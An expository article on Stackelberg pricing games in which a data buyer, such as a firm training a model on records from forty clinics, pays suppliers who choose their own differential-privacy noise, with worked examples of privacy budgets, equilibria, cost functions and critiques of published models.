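# Stackelberg Games for Buying Training Data from Suppliers Who Choose Their Own Privacy Noise

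## What is bought, and how a leader-follower game works

A Stackelberg game models a situation in which one party moves first and the others see that move before choosing their own. Economists devised it for firms competing in one market. Computer scientists now also apply it to buying training data. A buyer announces what it will pay, and many suppliers then independently decide how much random error to add to the data they provide. The buyer wants accurate data at a low cost, while each supplier wants to be paid and to reveal as little as possible.

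Suppose a firm wants a model to predict which patients will be back in hospital within a month of discharge. The records it needs are held by forty clinics, none of which wants to send them out. The usual solution is federated learning, in which each clinic keeps its records, computes how the model should change to fit them better, and sends only that update. But Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) note in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* that an attacker who sees the updates can sometimes reconstruct private data or work out whether a given person's record was in the set. Each clinic therefore adds random noise to its updates before sending them. More noise protects patients better but makes the updates less useful for training, so the firm pays the clinics to add less.

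### Privacy as a number

Paying by the unit requires a unit, and differential privacy supplies one. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in a single person's record, and let $M$ be a randomised procedure that turns a data set into something to release. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

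$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the output looks much the same whatever one patient's record contains. The number $\varepsilon$ is a privacy budget, so a larger $\varepsilon$ means less noise and less privacy. The $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail, and the guarantee is called "pure" when $\delta=0$.

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) interprets this guarantee in a way that lets people put a price on it. An $\varepsilon$-private use of a patient's record can multiply the probability of any event the patient fears, such as an insurer refusing cover, by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. That is an increase of about 11 percent at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a factor of about 20 at $\varepsilon=3$. A patient can in principle put a money value on a change of that size. The guarantee does not mean that nobody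 can ever be re-identified. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a software vendor's promise of that sort as an example of the claims that *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations judge.

In the central model of privacy, a trusted agency collects the raw data and adds noise to what it publishes. In the local model, each person randomises their data before sharing it, so they don't have to trust anyone else with the raw data. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) traces the local model to a survey method by Stanley Warner, in which a respondent gives the true answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question with probability 2/3 and the false one with probability 1/3. A "yes" is then twice as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no,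 so $\varepsilon=\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The surveyor can still estimate the true share of yeses, $p$. If 40 percent say yes, solving $\tfrac23p+\tfrac13(1-p)=0.4$ gives $p=20$ percent. The paper also shows that some learning tasks need exponentially more data under the local model than under the central one.

The clinics fall between these two. Strict local privacy would require patients to scramble their test results before telling their own doctor, which is unreasonable. Lowy and Razaviyayn use a guarantee in which patients trust their clinic but the clinic trusts no one else. Everything the clinic sends must be differentially private with respect to each record, and each clinic can set its own privacy budget. This guarantee is "local" in the sense that matters for a purchase, because the supplier adds the noise. However, the clinic receives the payment while the patients bear the privacy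 risk, so a model that gives the clinic a privacy cost assumes that the patients' loss somehow reaches it, perhaps through lawsuits or lost trust.

### How much noise a budget buys

Training takes many rounds, and each round releases information about the data. The budget $\varepsilon$ is hard to track across rounds because the exact combined guarantee of many different $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ releases is in general intractable to compute. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a version whose guarantees add. They define the privacy loss as the logarithm of how much more likely an output is under $D$ than under $D'$. Pure differential privacy caps this loss at $\varepsilon$. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or $\rho$-zCDP, lets it vary but keeps large values rare. It requires the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ (a measure of how far apart two distributions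 are) between $M(D)$ and $M(D')$ to be at most $\rho\alpha$ for every $\alpha>1$. Roughly, the loss then behaves like a normal variable with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. If one release satisfies $\rho_1$-zCDP and another satisfies $\rho_2$-zCDP, the two together satisfy $(\rho_1+\rho_2)$-zCDP.

The standard way to meet a budget $\rho$ is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise to the true answer. Its variance depends on the sensitivity $\Delta$, the most that one person's record can change the answer:

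$$\sigma^2=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\rho}.$$

Suppose a clinic with 1,000 discharged patients reports how many came back within a month. One record changes that count by at most 1, so $\Delta=1$. At $\rho=0.5$ the noise variance is 1 and the reported count is typically off by about one patient. At $\rho=0.005$ the variance is 100 and the typical error is ten patients. If around 150 patients came back, the count would typically vary by about eleven from chance alone, so even the noisier figure is useful to a firm pooling forty clinics.

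The gap is much wider for the patients. Bun and Steinke show that $\rho$-zCDP implies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy with $\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$. If $\delta$ is one in a million, $\rho=0.005$ gives $\varepsilon\approx0.53$, so no event becomes more than about 1.7 times as likely (leaving $\delta$ aside). Raising $\rho$ to 0.5 gives $\varepsilon\approx5.8$, and the limit rises to more than 300 times.

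If a clinic spreads a total budget of 0.5 evenly over 100 rounds, each round gets 0.005, so every release carries ten times the noise (in standard deviation) that a single release with the full budget would. Hu and Gong (2020), in *Trading Data For Learning*, split the budget this way in federated learning. With $m$ records per supplier, $T$ rounds and a cap $L$ on how strongly any single record can influence the model, their noise level is $\sigma_i=\frac{L}{m}\sqrt{2T/\rho_i}$, which is the Gaussian formula with $\Delta=2L/m$ and a budget of $\rho_i/T$ per round. They justify that sensitivity by saying the loss function is smooth, but smoothness alone does not imply it. It requires the cap $L$, which Lowy and Razaviyayn assume.

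A buyer can also price other kinds of noise in $\rho$, but the conversion needs care. Bun and Steinke's general rule converts a pure guarantee of $\varepsilon$ into $\rho=\varepsilon^2/2$. For Laplace noise, a common alternative to Gaussian, Harrison and Manurangsi (2025) proved in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* that the exact value is $\varepsilon+e^{-\varepsilon}-1$. At $\varepsilon=1$ the exact value is 0.37 and the general rule gives 0.5, so a buyer who paid per unit of $\rho$ using the general rule would overpay by about a third.

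### The order of moves

The buyer moves first by committing to an offer, which consists of a price, a total reward with a rule for sharing it, and perhaps a requested privacy level. After seeing the offer, each supplier chooses a privacy budget without knowing what the others picked. The suppliers then deliver their data and the buyer pays them.

The first step works because the firm commits to its offer. Once the clinics have agreed to add little noise, the firm would like to pay less than it promised, and clinics that expected it to do so would add more noise from the start. In practice, the last step can happen in stages. Hu and Gong's server announces a total reward, collects the privacy budgets that users choose, and pays each user a share in proportion to their budget. Training begins only after that, so the server pays before it receives any noisy updates.

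### A game with two clinics

Suppose the firm buys data from two clinics, A and B. Each chooses a low privacy budget ($\rho=0.1$) or a high one ($\rho=0.3$). The firm announces a reward pool of 4, 10 or 12 thousand dollars, which the clinics split in proportion to their budgets. The low budget costs a clinic one thousand dollars in lost privacy, and the high one costs three thousand. The table gives each clinic's payment minus its privacy cost, A's first, and the value of the data to the firm, all in thousands of dollars.

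| Budgets (A, B) | Pool of 4 | Pool of 10 | Pool of 12 | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| low, high | 0, 0 | 1.5, 4.5 | 2, 6 | 16 |
| high, low | 0, 0 | 4.5, 1.5 | 6, 2 | 16 |
| high, high | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 20 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others choose. With the pool of 10, if B chooses low, A gets 4 from low and 4.5 from high. If B chooses high, A gets 1.5 from low and 2 from high. High is A's best response either way, and by symmetry it is B's too.

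A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, where $U_i$ is supplier $i$'s payoff and $\rho_{-i}$ is everyone else's budgets, the budgets $\rho^e$ form a Nash equilibrium if, for each supplier $i$, $x=\rho_i^e$ maximises $U_i(x,\rho_{-i}^e)$ over all the budgets $x$ open to that supplier. With a pool of 10, the only equilibrium is (high, high), where each clinic earns 2. Each would earn 4 at (low, low), but either could then gain another 0.5 by switching to high alone. The sharing rule makes the clinics compete, which benefits the firm. With a pool of 4, the extra share no longer covers the extra privacy cost, and the only equilibrium is (low, low).

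The firm can do this arithmetic too. It uses backward induction, solving the last stage first and then choosing its own earlier move given that solution. A pool of 4 leads to (low, low) and leaves the firm 10 − 4 = 6. A pool of 10 leads to (high, high) and leaves 20 − 10 = 10, and a pool of 12 leaves 8. So the firm offers 10 and both clinics choose high. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes its best offer given that the followers will settle in a Nash equilibrium after seeing it. If $U_b(r,\rho)$ is the buyer's payoff from an offer $r$ and budgets $\rho$, and $\rho^e(r)$ is the suppliers' equilibrium response to $r$, then the equilibrium offer $r^*$ maximises $U_b(r,\rho^e(r))$.

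Suppose the clinics tell the firm that they will both go low unless the pool is 12. A firm that believes them expects to gain 6 from a pool of 4, nothing from a pool of 10 and 8 from a pool of 12, so it pays 12 and each clinic earns 3 instead of 2. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by changing plan alone. But the threat is not credible, because if the firm did offer 10, each clinic would do better by going high, whatever it had said beforehand. Subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out such plans by requiring the players' choices to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible earlier move, including moves that nobody expects. Backward induction rules them out automatically. Where each offer leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium among the suppliers, the Stackelberg equilibrium and the subgame perfect equilibrium are the same.

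Even in this toy example, the firm might have no best offer if it could choose any pool. Any pool above 8 thousand brings (high, high), so the firm could always do better by offering slightly less. At exactly 8 thousand, both clinics are indifferent and all four pairs of choices are Nash equilibria, so the firm cannot tell what it will get. It has a best offer only if the clinics break the tie in its favour. This is why the published models need proofs that an equilibrium exists and is unique.

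### Where the model came from

Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist, set out the leader-follower idea in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, published in Vienna in 1934 and translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). His subject was duopoly, a market with two sellers, which Augustin Cournot had written about in 1838 and Joseph Bertrand in 1883. He added the case in which one firm leads and the other adjusts to it. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, remarks in a comment on the book that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years.

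The economics of paying for privacy begins with Ghosh and Roth. In their market, a trusted party such as a hospital already holds everyone's data, and an analyst wants to buy an estimate from it. Individuals add no noise. They report how much they mind losing privacy, and an auction decides whose data to use and what to pay. Later models kept the payoff, which is payment minus privacy cost, with the cost rising in $\varepsilon$. Ghosh and Roth also proved that buying from a few cheap sellers is not enough for an accurate estimate. To estimate a count among 1,000 people to within 25, with a failure chance of at most one third, the analyst must buy a privacy budget of at least 0.01 from at least 900 of them.

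In *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013), each person chooses the variance of the noise on their own answer, trading privacy against the benefit of a more accurate statistical model. The game has no payments and no leader who moves first.

*The Value of Privacy* (Wang, Ying and Zhang, 2016) combined the two lines of research. In its model, an untrusted data collector first announces a payment scheme, and individuals then choose their own privacy levels. The paper defines the value of $\varepsilon$ units of privacy as the smallest payment at which choosing $\varepsilon$ is someone's best response in a Nash equilibrium. The payment must cover the privacy cost and also make $\varepsilon$ more attractive than every other level. In 2020, Hu and Gong applied this arrangement to federated learning, with privacy budgets measured in $\rho$.

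By 2024 Stackelberg pricing was common enough to have its own section in *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), next to auctions and bargaining. Recent papers keep the order of moves but change what the players control. In *FEDBUD* (Liu and Wang, 2026), the server sets payments, and the devices choose how much data to use and how much noise to add. In *Game-Theoretic Framework for Private Data Sharing in Vehicular Networks* (2026), the data consumer's terms include the number of servers. More servers mean less privacy loss, so more vehicles take part. The solution is to find the best offer for each feasible number of servers and compare them, much as the firm does with its three pools.

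Papers with "Stackelberg" in their titles can differ in who leads. In *Privacy Data Pricing* (2025), a market maker leads by setting a price, and the buyer follows by choosing the noise variance, and therefore how precise an answer to pay for.

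## Measuring privacy cost and model error

The two-clinic game ran on invented dollar figures. To use such a game in earnest, the firm needs a function for what each clinic loses at a given privacy budget, and another for how much the clinics' noise harms the model. With $p_i$ as the payment to supplier $i$, the payoffs are

$$U_i=p_i-c(\nu_i,\rho_i),\qquad U_b=-\frac{A}{\rho_1+\cdots+\rho_n}-(p_1+\cdots+p_n).$$

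Here $c$ is the privacy cost, and $\nu_i$ measures how strongly supplier $i$ minds losing privacy. $A$ is the money the buyer would lose to error if the budgets added up to one. The value of $A$ can be worked out from statistics, at least for simple tasks, but $c$ has to come from the suppliers, and there is little evidence on it.

### What a supplier loses

Hu and Gong list three natural shapes for $c$: linear ($\nu\rho$), quadratic ($\nu\rho^2$) and exponential ($e^{\nu\rho}$). A supplier could also bear a one-time flat cost for adding any amount of noise, as when a clinic has to install and audit the software.

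All four shapes can give the same cost at one budget and still predict different behaviour. Suppose each gives a cost of three thousand dollars for a budget of 0.3, the most a clinic can sell. The table shows the budget a clinic would sell if the firm paid a fixed price per unit of $\rho$, with prices in thousands of dollars.

| Cost function | Price 4 | Price 8 | Price 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $10\rho$ | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
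| Quadratic, $33.3\rho^2$ | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Exponential, $e^{4.62\rho}-1$ | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Flat, 3 for any amount of noise | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

With a linear cost, every unit of privacy budget costs the clinic ten thousand dollars, so it sells nothing below that price and its whole budget above it. With a quadratic cost, the first small amount of budget costs almost nothing, and the clinic sells $p/2\nu$ at price $p$, so doubling the price doubles the budget sold. With an exponential cost, the clinic sells nothing until the price passes $\nu$ and then sells $\ln(p/\nu)/\nu$, so each doubling of the price adds 0.15 to the budget sold.

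A flat cost gives the same row as a linear one, because a clinic that has paid it loses nothing more by selling more. But if the firm asks for a budget of only 0.1, the linear clinic's cost is one thousand dollars and the flat clinic's is three thousand. Real costs probably combine a flat part with a rising one. In *QI-DPFL* (Yuan and Wang, 2024), a supplier bears a linear privacy cost plus costs for data, computing and communication. These other costs do not depend on the budget, so they affect whether a supplier joins but not how much noise it adds.

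Some published cost functions have problems at zero or maximum privacy loss. Hu and Gong's exponential cost equals 1 at $\rho=0$, so a supplier who shares nothing still has a cost; the table subtracts that 1. *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (2015) sets both the cost and its slope to zero at no disclosure. Every supplier then sells a little at any positive price, so the model can't represent people who simply refuse. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) uses a cubic cost, chosen empirically, that stops rising at a maximum $\varepsilon$. Further privacy loss adds no cost, so a supplier paid by the unit would sell as much as the rules allow.

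The shape of the cost function also depends on the unit of privacy loss. A pure guarantee of $\varepsilon$ converts to at most $\rho=\varepsilon^2/2$. If $\rho$ is set to this bound, a cost linear in $\rho$ is quadratic in $\varepsilon$, while a cost linear in $\varepsilon$ grows only as the square root of $\rho$. In the second case, a supplier paid per unit of $\rho$ would sell either nothing or as much as it could.

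The exponential shape is the best justified, provided the exponent is $\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$-private release multiplies the chance of any bad outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so an outcome with an unavoidable probability $q$ and a cost of $H$ dollars adds an expected loss of at most $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)qH$. For a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000, this bound is about $11 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, $172 at $\varepsilon=1$ and $1,909 at $\varepsilon=3$. Above $\varepsilon\approx4.6$ the formula would give a probability above one, so the cost must level off at $9,900. *Differential Privacy* (2014) proposes an economic model for choosing $\varepsilon$ from quantities that people can estimate in practice, and $q$ and $H$ are of that kind.

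*Take it or Leave it* (2012) objects to modeling privacy cost as a function of $\varepsilon$ alone. In a survey run by a trusted analyst, a person bears the same privacy cost whether or not they take part, so under this model everyone would accept any positive payment, which is unlikely in practice. The objection is weaker when suppliers add their own noise, because a clinic that refuses sends nothing and has $\varepsilon = 0$. Refusing can still reveal something if the clinics with the most embarrassing records are the ones that refuse.

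### How noise becomes error

Now take the buyer's side, starting with the simplest purchase. Each supplier reports the same kind of number, such as the share of patients who came back within a month, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_i^2=\Delta^2/2\rho_i$. The buyer combines the reports with weights $w_i$ that add up to one. The noises are independent, so the variance of the result is $\sum w_i^2\sigma_i^2$. This is smallest when each weight is proportional to the report's precision, $1/\sigma_i^2$, which is itself proportional to $\rho_i$. Substituting those weights gives

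$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}=\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sum_i\rho_i}.$$

If each unit of variance costs the buyer $w$ dollars, the buyer's loss is $A/\sum\rho_i$, where $A=w\Delta^2/2$. The loss depends only on the total privacy budget $\sum\rho_i$, so it is the same whether one clinic sells 0.4 or four clinics sell 0.1 each. Doubling the total halves the loss.

Suppose two clinics have budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 and a sensitivity of 1, so the noise variances are 5 and 1.67. Weights of ¼ and ¾ give a variance of 1.25, as the formula predicts, and a plain average gives 1.67. If a third clinic joins with a budget of 0.01, the weighted variance falls slightly to 1.22, but the variance of the plain average jumps to 6.3. A buyer who averages without weights can therefore get a noisier result by accepting more data. To set the weights, the buyer must know each $\rho_i$, which is a problem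 when it cannot check the noise.

Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition*, found a similar rule for pure differential privacy. When users have different privacy levels, adding Laplace noise to each user's data and taking a weighted average is close to the best any method can do. Laplace noise has variance $2\Delta^2/\varepsilon^2$, so where this noise dominates the error, a buyer has to add up $\varepsilon^2$ across suppliers, and one supplier at $\varepsilon=2$ is worth four at $\varepsilon=1$.

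The formula $A/\sum\rho_i$ ignores the chance variation that reports have even without added noise. Ioannidis and Loiseau include it. If a report has chance variance $s^2$, its precision is $1/(s^2+\sigma_i^2)$, which cannot exceed $1/s^2$ however large the budget. Suppose forty clinics, each with 1,000 patients, report their readmission rates, and the true rate is 15 percent everywhere. The typical error of the combined estimate, in percentage points, is as follows.

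| Budget per clinic | Noise only, from $A/\sum\rho_i$ | Noise and chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.18 |

Going from 0.005 to 0.5 per clinic cuts the error by a quarter, whereas the simple formula predicts a tenfold cut. The formula is safe to use only where the added noise is much larger than the chance variation, and a buyer who uses it elsewhere will pay for precision they don't get.

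### Noise inside training

A model has many parameters and learns them over many rounds, so there is no single estimate whose variance the buyer can write down. What theorists use instead is a convergence bound, an upper limit on how far training can end up from the best model. In gradient descent each supplier sends its gradient $g_i$ (the direction in which its own loss rises fastest) plus noise $b_i$, and the server steps the other way:

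$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t-\eta\,\frac1n\sum_i\,(g_i+b_i).$$

Suppose the loss $f$ is $\beta$-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Smoothness limits how far the loss can stray from a straight-line prediction. Averaging over the noise, which has mean zero, leaves

$$\mathbb E\,[f(\theta^{t+1})]-f(\theta^t)\;\le\;-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla f(\theta^t)\|^2+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{d}{n^2}\sum_i\sigma_i^2 .$$

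The first term is the progress from the step, and the second is the damage from noise in all $d$ parameters. Near the best model, the gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't, so a fixed step size $\eta$ eventually no longer guarantees further progress.

Yuan and Wang use a standard bound for shrinking steps. If the loss is also $\lambda$-strongly convex (shaped like a bowl at least as steep as a certain parabola) and its gradient never exceeds $V$ in length, the final error after $T$ rounds is at most

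$$\frac{2\beta}{\lambda^2T}\Big(V^2+\frac{d}{n^2}\sum_i\sigma_i^2\Big),$$

where the noise is the same in every round. Now let every supplier hold $m$ records and spread an equal total budget evenly over the rounds. If no record's gradient is longer than $C$, then $\sigma_i^2=2C^2T/(m^2\rho_i)$, and the noise part of the bound becomes

$$\frac{4\beta dC^2}{\lambda^2m^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sum_i\rho_i}.$$

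This has the same form as $A/\sum\rho_i$, which is a decent reason to keep using that form for training. $T$ cancels, so extra rounds shrink the $V^2$ term but don't change the noise term. Doubling the records at each clinic reduces the noise term as much as quadrupling every budget. The noise term is proportional to the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times the total budget for the same noise.

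The form $B+A/\sum\rho_i$ does not hold when suppliers are unequal, because Yuan and Wang's server takes a plain average, which gives $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum 1/\rho_i$ in place of $1/\sum\rho_i$. The bound also assumes a strongly convex loss with gradients capped by $V$. The gradients of such a loss grow without limit, so the cap can hold only if the parameters stay in a bounded region, and neural networks are not convex. A buyer can reasonably take the form $B+A/\sum\rho_i$ from this theory and fit the constants to trial runs, but the theoretical constants come from an upper bound and may not predict the actual error well.

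### The smoothness slip

Hu and Gong derive their sensitivity from smoothness, which limits how much one record's gradient can change between two models. Sensitivity instead measures how much the gradient can change when one record is swapped for another at the same model. Suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ predicts a patient's length of stay $x$, with loss $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$. The gradient is $\theta-x$, which changes by exactly as much as $\theta$ does, so the loss is smooth with constant 1. Hu and Gong's proof would treat that 1 as a cap on the gradient and put the sensitivity at $2/m$. But swapping a patient who stayed 3 days for one who stayed 300 moves the average gradient by $297/m$. Noise set for $2/m$ would protect that patient with a privacy budget about 22,000 times larger than the clinic agreed to, since $\rho$ grows with the square of the sensitivity.

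A Lipschitz bound on the loss fixes the proof, because it caps the length of every record's gradient at some $G$, and two such gradients differ by at most $2G$. Squared error has no such bound unless the data and the parameters are bounded, so practitioners usually clip, shrinking any record's gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$. This guarantees a sensitivity of $2C/m$ for any loss. Yuan and Wang also derive $2C/m$ from a clipping threshold, but they add the noise to the model's gradients and state the cap for its parameters, when the cap has to apply to each record's gradient.

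Halving the clipping threshold $C$ cuts $A$ to a quarter, but it also distorts the gradients of unusual patients, and increasing the budget does not remove that distortion.

### What people accept

None of this gives the firm a value for $\nu$. The most direct evidence on $\varepsilon$ comes from *To Share or Not to Share* (Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal, 2023), an online experiment with 311 lay people, mostly in the UK. Participants imagined sharing either their medical record for research or thirty days of chat messages to help build a free language app. Each person made 225 yes-or-no decisions covering nine values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 10 and five sizes of data set. Instead of $\varepsilon$, they saw a statement that misuse could occur in 1 out of some number of cases. This was sensible because non-experts struggle to judge how much protection a given $\varepsilon$ provides, as *What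 Are the Chances?* (2023) notes.

Weiss and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers to find the $\varepsilon$ at which half the responses were refusals. It was 1.12 overall, 2.09 for medical records and 0.17 for chat messages, and it depended heavily on how many other people were in the data set.

| People in the data set | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
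| Medical records | 0.08 | 0.80 | 2.18 | 4.02 | 5.93 |
| Chat messages | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.58 | 3.01 |
| Both scenarios | 0.00 | 0.31 | 1.29 | 2.81 | 4.54 |

The size effect follows from the design, which assumes a trusted curator and combines $\varepsilon$ and the number of people into one risk figure, so the displayed risk falls as the group grows. Clinics that add their own noise do not get this protection, because an attacker can examine each clinic's updates separately. A more serious limitation for a buyer is that the experiment offered no payment for the data. It measured who would share for a good cause, so the price at which the others would agree remains unknown.

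Dekel, Cummings and colleagues (2022) used real money in *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior*. In 41 sessions at Cornell, students and others played in groups of eight, and each person divided $10 between themselves and a group account in each of seven rounds. At the end, an announcer read out each person's choice from one round, but with some probability a random number replaced the true one. Varying that probability gave seven privacy levels, from full privacy ($\varepsilon=0$) to none. Average contributions rose from 30.9 percent of the $10 under full privacy to 46.9 percent with none. A 1 percent rise in $e^{\varepsilon}$ raised contributions by 0.07 percent, and a 1 percent rise in the price of giving lowered them by 0.23 percent. One extra unit of $\varepsilon$ therefore raised contributions about as much as a 26 percent cut in the price of giving.

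That is a usable exchange rate between privacy and money, but it comes from a different decision. The participants gave more because others might see them, and were not asked how much they would charge to be seen. The response may be much weaker outside the laboratory. Apple has collected health-app data at $\varepsilon=2$ per day and the 2020 US census used $\varepsilon=19.61$, but Dekel and colleagues suspect that most users do not know what level of protection they get.

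Even a survey that asked for prices would have to word the question carefully. The experiments in *What Is Privacy Worth* found a large gap between what people would pay to protect their data and what they would accept to give up that protection. A data buyer needs the second figure, because suppliers start out with their privacy.

### Measuring the loss instead of asking

*Game-Theoretic Framework for Private Data Sharing in Vehicular Networks* starts from what an attacker could learn. Each car sends its location $f_d$ times a minute, each time to one of $s$ servers picked at random, and the servers jointly compute the combined data without showing one another their inputs. No server holds a whole journey. The researchers took one day of locations from 2,927 Beijing taxis, recorded every minute, and thinned each trip to between one point every two minutes and one every ten. They rebuilt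 the route from the remaining points and scored its similarity to the true one, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the shapes of two curves. More frequent points gave a closer match. They summarised the result as

$$L(f_d,s)=1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(r+p)f_d+q}{s}\Big),$$

where 1 means the attacker recovers the route completely. A driver with sensitivity $e_i$ joins if the payment exceeds $e_iL$.

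Only $r=12.447$ comes from the taxi data. The researchers picked $p=0.1$ and $q=10$ by hand, and $q$ has a large effect. With ten servers and one point a minute, the loss is 0.71 from $r$ alone and 0.90 with all three parameters. The sensitivities $e_i$, which convert a reconstructed route into a monetary cost, are simulated. To test participation, the researchers gave 100 simulated cars random values between 0.1 and 0.9. The study therefore measures exposure well but doesn't establish its cost. Its exposure measure also isn't a privacy budget, and it covers only the attack the researchers tried.

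### Signs that a function is wrong

A buyer can catch many errors by checking cases where the answer is obvious. A supplier who shares no data should lose no privacy, but in the taxi formula a car that sends nothing ($f_d=0$) still loses 0.86 of its privacy with five servers, because of $q$. Raising the payment should also never drive suppliers away. The same paper correctly defines participation as the share of drivers whose sensitivity falls below a threshold, but its formula uses the bell-shaped density instead of the cumulative share, so beyond some point higher pay would bring in fewer cars.

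Another useful check is to hold every supplier's budget fixed and add more suppliers. Independent noises partly cancel, so the error should fall. In Hu and Gong's model it doesn't. They write the model's accuracy as

$$\frac12\Big[1+\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_i\log(1+d\eta^2\sigma_i^2)\Big)\Big].$$

If $d\eta^2\sigma_i^2=1$ for every clinic, the accuracy formula gives 75 percent with two clinics and also with forty. This happens because an earlier step in the derivation replaces the squared length of the average update with the average of the squared lengths. That is a valid upper bound, but it ignores the cancellation of noise across clinics and inflates the noise term by a factor of $n$. Using $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum\sigma_i^2$ in the formula instead gives 83 percent with two clinics and 99 percent with forty. The suppliers also share a fixed reward, so each sells less privacy budget as more join,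 and the model predicts that recruiting another identical clinic lowers accuracy. The derivation also drops a factor of $L^2$ when it substitutes the noise level into the formula, which is harmless only if $L=1$.

The taxi study has a milder form of the problem. It assumes that a map square with $n$ location samples is worth $1-1/(1+100e^{-1/\sqrt n})$ to the buyer. This value is already 0.974 at one sample and rises to only about 0.990 as $n$ grows, so the buyer cares almost entirely about whether a square has any data and gains little from additional samples.

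Sometimes, however, extra suppliers don't help even though the functions are fine. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2021) studies suppliers who receive no payment but benefit from an accurate model. In the simplest version, each supplier picks $\rho_i$ to minimise $\nu\rho_i+A/P$, where $P$ is the total budget. Any supplier who contributes a positive amount stops where $\nu=A/P^2$, so $P=\sqrt{A/\nu}$ however many suppliers there are. When a new supplier joins, the others cut back by exactly what it adds. With a quadratic cost $\nu\rho_i^2$ the total does grow, but only as the cube root of the number of suppliers, so it takes eight times as many to halve the error. The paper proves a general result for linear regression. With linear costs the error never shrinks to zero, and with costs that rise faster it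 shrinks to zero more slowly than the usual $1/n$. The fixed-budget check distinguishes this situation from badly chosen functions, because here the error falls as it should until the suppliers adjust their own noise.

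## Finding the best price per unit of privacy loss

With a quadratic privacy cost and the error formula $A/\sum\rho_i$, we can solve the game by hand. The buyer posts the same price $p$ per unit of privacy budget for every supplier. Supplier $i$ then chooses a budget $\rho_i$ and gains $p\rho_i-c_i\rho_i^2$, where $c_i$ is its privacy sensitivity. Liu and Wang also use a quadratic cost and call it widely adopted. It is probably popular because it keeps the algebra simple.

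Backward induction starts with the suppliers. Each sells until a little more budget would cost as much as it earns, $2c_i\rho_i=p$, which gives the usual response to a quadratic cost:

$$\rho_i=\frac{p}{2c_i}.$$

No supplier's payment depends on what the others sell, so each can choose its best budget without predicting the others' choices. These choices form the Nash equilibrium, in which supplier $i$ gains $p^2/4c_i$.

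The buyer can now predict what any price will bring. Let $S=\sum 1/(2c_i)$, which is the total budget that a price of 1 would attract. A price of $p$ attracts $pS$ and costs the buyer $p\times pS$, so the buyer wants to minimise

$$\frac{A}{pS}+p^2S .$$

Setting the derivative $-A/(p^2S)+2pS$ to zero gives the best price:

$$p^3=\frac{A}{2S^2}.$$

The second derivative is positive at every price, so there is only one minimum.

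### Three clinics

Suppose $A=64$ and the firm buys from three clinics with $c=0.5$, 1 and 1. Money is in thousands of dollars and budgets are in units of 0.1, so a budget of 2 means $\rho=0.2$. Then $S=1+0.5+0.5=2$ and $p^3=64/8=8$, so the best price is 2.

| Price | Budgets sold | Loss to error | Payments | Buyer's total cost | Clinics' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 32 | 2 | 34 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
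| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 2, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 10.7 | 18 | 28.7 | 4.5, 2.25, 2.25 |

Compared with a price of 2, a price of 1 saves the firm 6 in payments but increases its loss from error by 16. A price of 3 adds 10 in payments and reduces the loss from error by only 5.3. The clinics also have no reason to change the budgets they sell. At a price of 2, the first clinic receives 4 and loses 2 in privacy, for a net gain of 2. If it sold a budget of 1 or 3 instead, its net gain would be 1.5.

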